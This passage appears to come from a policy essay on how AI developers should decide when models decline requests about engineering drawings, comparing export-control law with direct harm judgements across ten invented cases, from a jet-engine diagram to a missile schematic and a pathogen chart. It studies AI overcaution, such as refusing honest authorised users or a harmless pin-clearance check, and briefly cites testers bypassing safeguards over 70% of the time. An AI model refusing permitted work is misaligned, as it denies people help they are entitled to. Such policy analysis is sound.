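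Kucherenko and colleagues cite a similar result in cybersecurity, where Campbell and colleagues found in 2026 that models refused more often when users said they had authorization. Nobody has shown the same effect for engineering drawings or for the largest models. If it carries over, an engineer who truthfully says she works for a defence contractor could get less help than one who says nothing. Developers should test for this, because honest users would otherwise learn to leave out useful information.

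They should also record why a model declined. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) separate refusals for safety from refusals because the model is unable to do the task, and they label more than 8,600 examples from public training data. The two are easy to confuse with drawings, where "I can't help with this image" may mean that the drawing looks like a weapon or that the scan is too blurred to read. The user needs to know which, because a better scan would fix only the second problem.

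Models may also decline too rarely when they can't read something. In Humanity's First Exam, only 4% of the model's wrong answers were noncommittal.

### Harm that depends on the image and the question together

HarmBench, a 2024 test made up of 510 harmful requests that a model should refuse, includes 110 that combine an image with text, according to von Recum and colleagues. Its categories include weapons, drugs and cybercrime.

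Harm is harder to recognise when neither the image nor the question looks dangerous alone. For example, a user might send a photograph of two bottles of cleaning fluid and ask, "Can I mix these for tougher stains?" If the labels show bleach and ammonia, answering "yes" could put the user in hospital, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. To recognise the danger, the model has to read the labels and connect them to both the question and the chemistry.

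The text of a question about a drawing often gives no sign that the answer is sensitive. "How far apart are these holes, in inches?" is a reasonable question about a shelf bracket. If the image is the production drawing of an F-35 bracket, the answer is probably technical data under the ITAR. A filter that examined only the text could not distinguish the two requests.

No public benchmark appears to test how models handle export-controlled drawings. One reason is that publishing a collection of them could itself break the law. The Law Reform Institute, which tested whether models would give controlled answers, kept its subject categories secret. Researchers could still learn a good deal by inventing pairs of drawings that differ only in one tolerance, or in whether the title names a tractor or a tank, and recording both the dangerous answers and the unnecessary refusals.

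### Why drawings are harder to police than text

A written request for a weapon usually has to describe the weapon, but a drawing of a weapon part may contain no suspicious words. The sensitive information could be one tolerance on a bearing seat, printed in the same type as forty harmless dimensions. To find it, a safety filter would have to read the sheet as closely as the model that answers the question. The results on full sheets suggest that the filter would often make mistakes, and that giving it close-ups along with the whole image would help.

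The text on a drawing may not be enough for a model to decide whether to refuse, because a user can crop the title block or replace it with a false one. Most people who crop a drawing want the model to look at one detail, so a missing title block is weak evidence of bad intent.

The shape may not settle the question either, because civil and military products share so many parts. Quadrant and the government argued for more than three years about whether Quadrant's magnets had commercial equivalents, and both had far more information than a model would get from an image. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the hose coupling shows that function can be hard to infer even from a complete three-dimensional model.

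A circuit's danger may lie in how its components are connected, and models read connections less reliably than components. Thousands of harmless products, including garage door openers, contain a battery, a switch and a radio receiver. A filter that listed these components but misread the wiring could flag a garage door opener and miss a dangerous device made from the same parts.

A model also has to do part of the task before it can decide whether to refuse. It has to identify the part in a drawing to tell whether it belongs to a missile, and it may have to read the dimensions to distinguish a sensitive version from an ordinary one. A developer could let the model do this internally and then decide how much to tell the user. But if the model misreads the drawing, it may refuse a harmless request or answer a dangerous one, even if its policy is well written.

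## The legal lines applied to ten diagram requests

The cases yield eight tests that a developer could use to decide what a model should withhold. A test is of little use unless the model can observe the facts it depends on and the result relates to harm.

| Test | Can a model observe it? | Does it track harm? | Case that shows its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to a listed item | Sometimes, from the title block or the shape | Loosely, because the lists include trivial parts | Quadrant: more than three years of dispute over whether magnets were military parts |
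| Decisive for a threshold | Rarely, because one sheet seldom gives the whole machine's performance | Fairly well for factories, badly just below the threshold | The 400 MHz rule: ten small refinements, none decisive alone |
| Adds know-how | Partly, because the model sees its own answer but not what the user knows | Well for weapons, badly for ordinary engineering | Intelsat 708: reviewers passed on know-how just by asking questions |
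| Machine-executable | Yes | Only in combination with the object | Encryption: volunteers rebuilt PGP from a printed book |
| Already public | Often, with a search tool, but not whether an official approved the release | Well for most engineering, badly for pathogens | Fouchier's H5N1 paper |
| From open research | Seldom, because the answer may be in a contract | Poorly | Roth: controlled drone data that looked like ordinary university work |
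| New synthesis | Yes, if it keeps track of its sources | Mainly where the worst outcome is catastrophic | *The Progressive*: the judge wavered on how much the article would help |
| Who receives it | Seldom, without verification | Purpose matters a great deal, nationality much less | The June 2026 directive: Anthropic could not check nationality, so it cut off everyone |

A model can best apply the tests that concern its own answer. For example, it can detect when it is about to write G-code, but it has no access to a research contract or a passport.

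The list test may become easier to apply. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports promising early results from asking language models to match items to entries on the Commerce Control List. IAPS wants BIS to run a pilot programme, and says the models still need testing on more realistic inputs and a wider variety of items.

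Some of the facts that decide a part's legal status are never on the drawing, so better models won't solve the whole problem. Under eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, a part that a company developed for both military and civil products can fall outside the ITAR, but the company must have documents from the time of development that show this, such as marketing plans or contracts. If the company has lost those documents, the part may stay on the Munitions List.

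### Ten requests

A developer could judge harm directly instead of using the legal tests, by estimating how much an answer would help a user who intended harm (uplift) and how bad the result could be (severity). The model would normally withhold information only if both were substantial, though a potentially catastrophic outcome could justify caution even when the uplift was small.

All the drawings below are invented. Except in the last request, the user is a foreigner abroad, and the table assumes that the Law Reform Institute is right to treat the developer as the exporter of the model's answer.

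| Request | Would the answer need a licence? | Uplift and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a textbook diagram of a jet engine | No | Both low |
| Explain a patent figure of a missile's folding fin | Not for the figure, but perhaps for the explanation | Low uplift, moderate severity |
| Supply one missing value for a civil water pump | Usually not | Real uplift, low severity |
| Convert the units on an army stove drawing marked for restricted distribution | Probably not, despite the mark | Both low |
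| Turn a scanned drawing into a machine file, when the part may be a gun receiver | Probably, if it is a receiver | Both high, if it is a receiver |
| Find the fault in a missile guidance schematic | Yes | Both high |
| Reconcile four public diagrams of an air-defence radar | Possibly | Both moderate |
| Check a toleranced bracket for a fighter aircraft | Yes | Both low |
| Interpret a figure from an open pathogen paper | Not for the figure, and unclear for anything new | Uncertain uplift, extreme severity |
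| Tell an American which valve failure at a chlorine store would release the most gas | No | Moderate uplift, high severity |

### The engine, the patent and the pump

The student with the textbook diagram wants to know how the turbine drives the compressor, and the model should answer. The controls on engine technology cover much more advanced material. According to the eCFR, the Commerce list covers technology "required" to make cooled turbine blades for gas at 1,420 °C or more. It also covers methods for making certain small, angled cooling holes in such blades, but not straight round ones. If the student then asks why blades have cooling holes, the model can still answer in full. Only a request to design the holes for a particular high-temperature blade would come close to what the list covers, and few people without an engine factory could use the design.

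The second user wants to know what the numbered parts in the patent figure do. The ITAR treat patents available "at any patent office" as public domain, according to Stony Brook University, so foreign patents count too. Explaining the figure to a foreigner could still be a defense service, but a patent's text normally explains the numbered parts already, so the model adds little by repeating this. The model should explain the figure and decline to supply production dimensions for the fin, which patents rarely give. If it has a search tool, it should also check that the figure comes from the patent, since anyone can type a patent number under a drawing.

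The pump drawing doesn't give the size of the gap between the impeller and the casing. The model should propose a range, state its assumptions and suggest checking the manufacturer's manual. If the developer had it withhold everything that added know-how, the model would refuse this request, although it is among the most useful of the ten and almost harmless.

An ordinary pump can still need a licence because of who is buying it or what it will be used for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that BIS can tell a company, even orally, that a particular sale needs one. A model receives no such notices and has to rely on the conversation. The model should stop helping if the user mentions a nerve agent plant.

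The pump may also change as the conversation goes on. Under BIS rules, modifying an item's design creates a new item that needs its own classification. The Commerce list covers some pumps for liquid rocket propellant above a stated speed or pressure. If a user keeps asking for a faster shaft and then asks for seals that resist propellant, the design may no longer be a water pump, and the model should judge the pump it is now helping to design.

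### The marked stove and the scanned part

The stove drawing carries Distribution Statement D, which limits it to the Defense Department and its American contractors. The user wants the dimensions in millimetres. Despite the mark, the drawing may not need an export licence, because an army stove is probably not on the Munitions List.

Converting inches to millimetres adds almost nothing to the drawing, and the stove is harmless. The model should point out the mark, in case the user uploaded the drawing by mistake, and then convert the figures. It cannot verify that the user has permission, but it doesn't need to investigate over a stove. If the marked drawing showed a missile's seeker, the part that finds the target, the mark would strengthen the concern the object already raises, and the model should do no more than say what kind of drawing it is.

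The scanned drawing is harder because someone has cropped off the title block. It shows a metal housing that could be a rifle receiver or a paintball marker body, and the user wants G-code. The Commerce Department's firearm clause, in the eCFR, covers only files posted online, but a private file could still need a licence under the ordinary rules if the part is a receiver.

Here the model should rely more on the part's shape than on the user's description, because anyone can call a receiver a paintball part. If the drawing shows a fitting for compressed air and no room for a cartridge, the model can write the file and tell the user to have a machinist review it. If the housing is clearly for a firearm, the model should explain the drawing but not convert it to G-code or a CAD model. When the model can't tell which part it is, it should withhold the file and say why, so a paintball owner can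 upload the full sheet.

### The schematic, the radar and the chlorine store

The user asks why one sensor's output stays flat in their own guidance schematic. China Great Wall wanted almost exactly this kind of help from the Intelsat reviewers. Under both the law and the harm test, the model should decline and offer no hints. It can still explain in general terms what a gyroscope measures.

The Commerce rules for satellites distinguish reading data from diagnosing a fault. According to the eCFR, converting a satellite's raw sensor readings into engineering units does not by itself make them controlled. But the rules do control technology "required" for repairing many satellites in orbit, including analysis of faults "beyond established procedures". A developer could adopt a similar distinction for equipment that is sensitive but not a weapon. The model would help a user follow the manufacturer's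 troubleshooting chart but would not help diagnose faults beyond it.

A camera drone uses some of the same sensors as a missile, and a drone owner may also need help with a sensor whose reading stays flat. The model should help unless the diagram or the conversation points to a weapon. Models read labels more reliably than wiring, so a connector labelled "warhead" is better evidence of a weapon than the circuit's layout.

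The four radar diagrams come from public websites and conflict on how the radar processes its signals. The user wants one correct version. According to the argument in Just Security, resolving the conflicts could create new controlled data. The result would mostly help a country that was building or jamming radars, which limits the number of dangerous users but not the damage each could do.

The model could draw the general sequence found in any radar textbook and list the points on which the four diagrams differ, without identifying which is right for the named system. This would give a historian most of what she needed, but an engineer planning to jam the radar would still have to find out which diagram to trust.

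The chlorine request exposes the largest gap in the law. An American uploads a piping diagram of a waterworks and asks which single valve failure would release the most chlorine. Nothing is leaving the country and the equipment is ordinary, so export controls don't restrict the answer, although a large release could kill people living nearby.

Safety engineers have to ask this question, so a flat refusal would be a mistake. The model could instead check whether each tank can be isolated and has a safe path for excess pressure, and whether there are gas detectors. It would list any protections that seemed to be missing but would not rank the ways to cause a release. A saboteur could learn something from that list, but the plant needs it to install the missing protections. A developer could make the ranking available to verified plant operators.

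### The bracket

The user uploads the production drawing of the F-35 door bracket and asks whether a 7.990 mm pin will fit its holes, which may measure from 8.000 to 8.015 mm. The pin fits with 0.010 to 0.025 mm to spare, which takes two subtractions to work out.

Yet giving a foreigner that answer could be an unlicensed defense service, and repeating the dimensions could be an export of technical data. The result would change if other aircraft used the same part, according to the eCFR's entry for aircraft parts and the corresponding entry on the Commerce list. The table covers only cases where no exception applies.

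| Where manufacturers use the bracket | Rules for its drawing |
|---|---|
| On the F-35 only | ITAR |
| On the F-35 and the F-22 | ITAR |
| On the F-35 and the F-16 | EAR, as a part for military aircraft |
| On the F-16 only, to hold a fluid hose | EAR, in a lighter group that also includes map cases and urine collection bags |

Apart from anti-terrorism controls, the licence requirements for that lighter group apply only to China, Russia and Venezuela. A bolt for the F-35's door would not count as "specially designed", because the exclusion for common hardware covers fasteners, though it does not name brackets. These differences do not change what someone could do with the drawing.

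The law's defenders can reasonably reply that officials cannot assess every part of a fighter one by one, and that a rule covering nearly all of them is simple to apply and hard to get around. The rule also denies spare parts to hostile air forces. That mattered for Iran's F-14s, but the United States has sold the F-35 only to allies and partners, so no adversary has a fleet of them to repair. An ally can become an adversary, as Iran did, so a government may want to control drawings now. That is a sensible precaution for a state that plans far ahead, but it gives a chatbot little reason to treat a question about a pin as dangerous.

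The Commerce rules make a better distinction for aircraft access doors. They restrict build-to-print drawings, which tell a capable factory what to make, less than the methods engineers use to design such doors. One licence exception is available for the drawings but not for the design methods. This makes sense because a factory can use a drawing to make another copy of the same door, while a design method can help with the next aircraft.

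If harm were the only concern, the model should do the subtraction. A developer worried about liability could have its public chatbot explain how to calculate clearance, using made-up numbers. The ITAR exclude general engineering principles from technical data, and the user can then do the subtraction herself. The model should tell her that the drawing appears to be export-controlled and that her employer may have an approved system for such work, without implying that she has asked for something dangerous. A defence contractor with a verified account could get the full answer.

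The developer should also keep the model from applying this caution too broadly. If nothing in a drawing of a similar bracket indicates which aircraft it belongs to, or whether it belongs to one at all, the model should just check the pin.

### The pathogen figure

A bar chart from an open-access paper raises the opposite problem. The chart shows how well several altered strains of an invented virus spread between laboratory animals. The user first asks what the bars mean, then which alterations to combine for the greatest effect, and finally how to make them.

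Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the EAR control proprietary information about producing pathogens such as Nipah virus and the 1918 flu, but not published information. The chart is published, so the EAR do not control it. Before publication, its status might have depended on where the researchers worked, because the ITAR, in FindLaw's copy, limit their research exclusion to accredited American institutions. Location no longer matters once the paper is openly available.

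The law is less clear about the rest of the conversation. The paper reports tests of certain strains, so a recommendation to combine untested alterations would be new. But a developer relying on a simple "already public" rule would probably miss this distinction, since the model would recognise the journal and treat the whole subject as public.

The case for answering everything is strong. The paper is available to anyone, most people who ask about it are students or scientists, and public-health laboratories need to know which changes to watch for. A trained virologist could work out much of the rest without help, and someone with no laboratory skills might fail even with excellent instructions. On this view, a refusal would inconvenience thousands of harmless people and stop almost no one who intends harm.

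The argument is persuasive about the chart but weaker about the method. Some people have more training than a complete beginner but less than a virologist, and a model could supply the judgement they lack. Bloomfield and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed in mid-2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology. They also thought, in December 2025, that the models probably did not yet have the skills most critical for making a weapon. Much stronger models have appeared since, so their assessment no longer offers much reassurance.

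The model should explain the chart, including what the researchers measured, how uncertain the results are and why disease surveillance teams would care. It should decline to recommend combinations, turn the paper's methods into a working protocol or troubleshoot a failed attempt, even if each step appears somewhere in the open literature. A vetted laboratory could get more help with the work it had described.

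The bracket drawing meets nearly every legal test because it is unpublished, specific to a listed weapon and precise to a few thousandths of a millimetre, while the chart meets almost none. If the developer had to refuse one of the two users and followed the law, it would wrongly refuse the one with the bracket drawing.

### Whether to copy the law

Some people still think developers should adopt the legal categories. Officials and courts have refined these categories through decades of disputes, and anyone can read them, neither of which is true of a developer's private rules about danger. Common categories would also stop companies from competing to refuse less. The law can even cover unlisted items because of their end use or end user, as SIPRI notes. And if the Law Reform Institute is right that the categories already bind developers, adopting them is a matter of complying with the law.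 The Institute points out in Just Security that the agencies have adapted before, to cryptography and 3D printing.

But the categories depend on facts that a chatbot doesn't have. Tech Policy Press notes that officials designed these controls for single transfers of an identifiable item between two parties, whereas anyone can use a hosted model at any time. Some developers can restrict who receives a model. Mayer Brown (2026) describes one company that, at the government's request, first released its new models to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. This is practical for a few dozen organisations, but not for every user who wants help with a pump.

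Adopting the categories wouldn't make a model's safeguards reliable either. The Institute cites research in which professional testers got past such defences more than 70% of the time. Even if the safeguards worked perfectly, the categories would still misclassify the bracket and the pathogen chart. Developers have to obey the law where it applies to them, but they can do much of that through contracts, verified accounts and restricted workspaces, and they don't need to teach the model that everything on the Munitions List is dangerous.

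Others would ignore the law and judge harm directly, because export controls have many purposes besides preventing the harm a user might do. A direct judgement doesn't depend on what the current list contains. A model that judges this way can help the engineer check her pin, and can take account of a threat inside the country, as with the chlorine store. Of the three approaches, this one comes closest to serving the purpose of a refusal.

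Its weakness is that the estimates can be extremely unstable. Suppose ten people who intend harm ask about the pathogen chart, and each full answer adds one chance in a million of an outbreak that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is ten. If the added chance is one in a billion, it is a hundredth of a death. Nobody can measure chances that small, so two careful developers could adopt opposite policies. Judge Warren faced the same problem with the hydrogen bomb article.

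Models may also judge individual users badly, as some small models did with people who said they were lawyers. A developer starting from scratch might overlook dangers that investigators have already found. For example, few people would guess that asking a rocket engineer about a flat signal could help him more than giving him a drawing.

The remaining view is that developers should borrow the law's structure but not its lists. The most useful legal distinctions are based on what a piece of information does. They distinguish the one decisive detail from the forty others, reading a document from diagnosing a fault, a drawing from a file that a machine can run, and public facts from a conclusion drawn from them. A model can often identify these differences in its own answer without knowing the user's nationality. They also allow partial help, which was the best response to most of the difficult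 requests above.

Every one of those distinctions applies to the water pump as well as to the missile, so a model that applied them to every subject would refuse to suggest a gap for the pump's impeller. The developer first has to choose a short list of subjects by how severe the harm could be, which brings back some of the uncertainty of judging harm directly. But choosing a few subjects in advance, with expert advice, is easier than estimating the danger of each message, and other people can criticise the choice if the developer publishes it.

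Partial help also has the weaknesses seen in the example of the milling machine's housing. A narrow refusal can reveal which detail is decisive, and the model may not know which one it is. For subjects on the short list, the developer may therefore have to withhold a whole group of details, such as all the fine tolerances on a missile part, even though some of them are harmless. Government experts could help choose the group, much as the NNSA helped Anthropic with its nuclear classifier.
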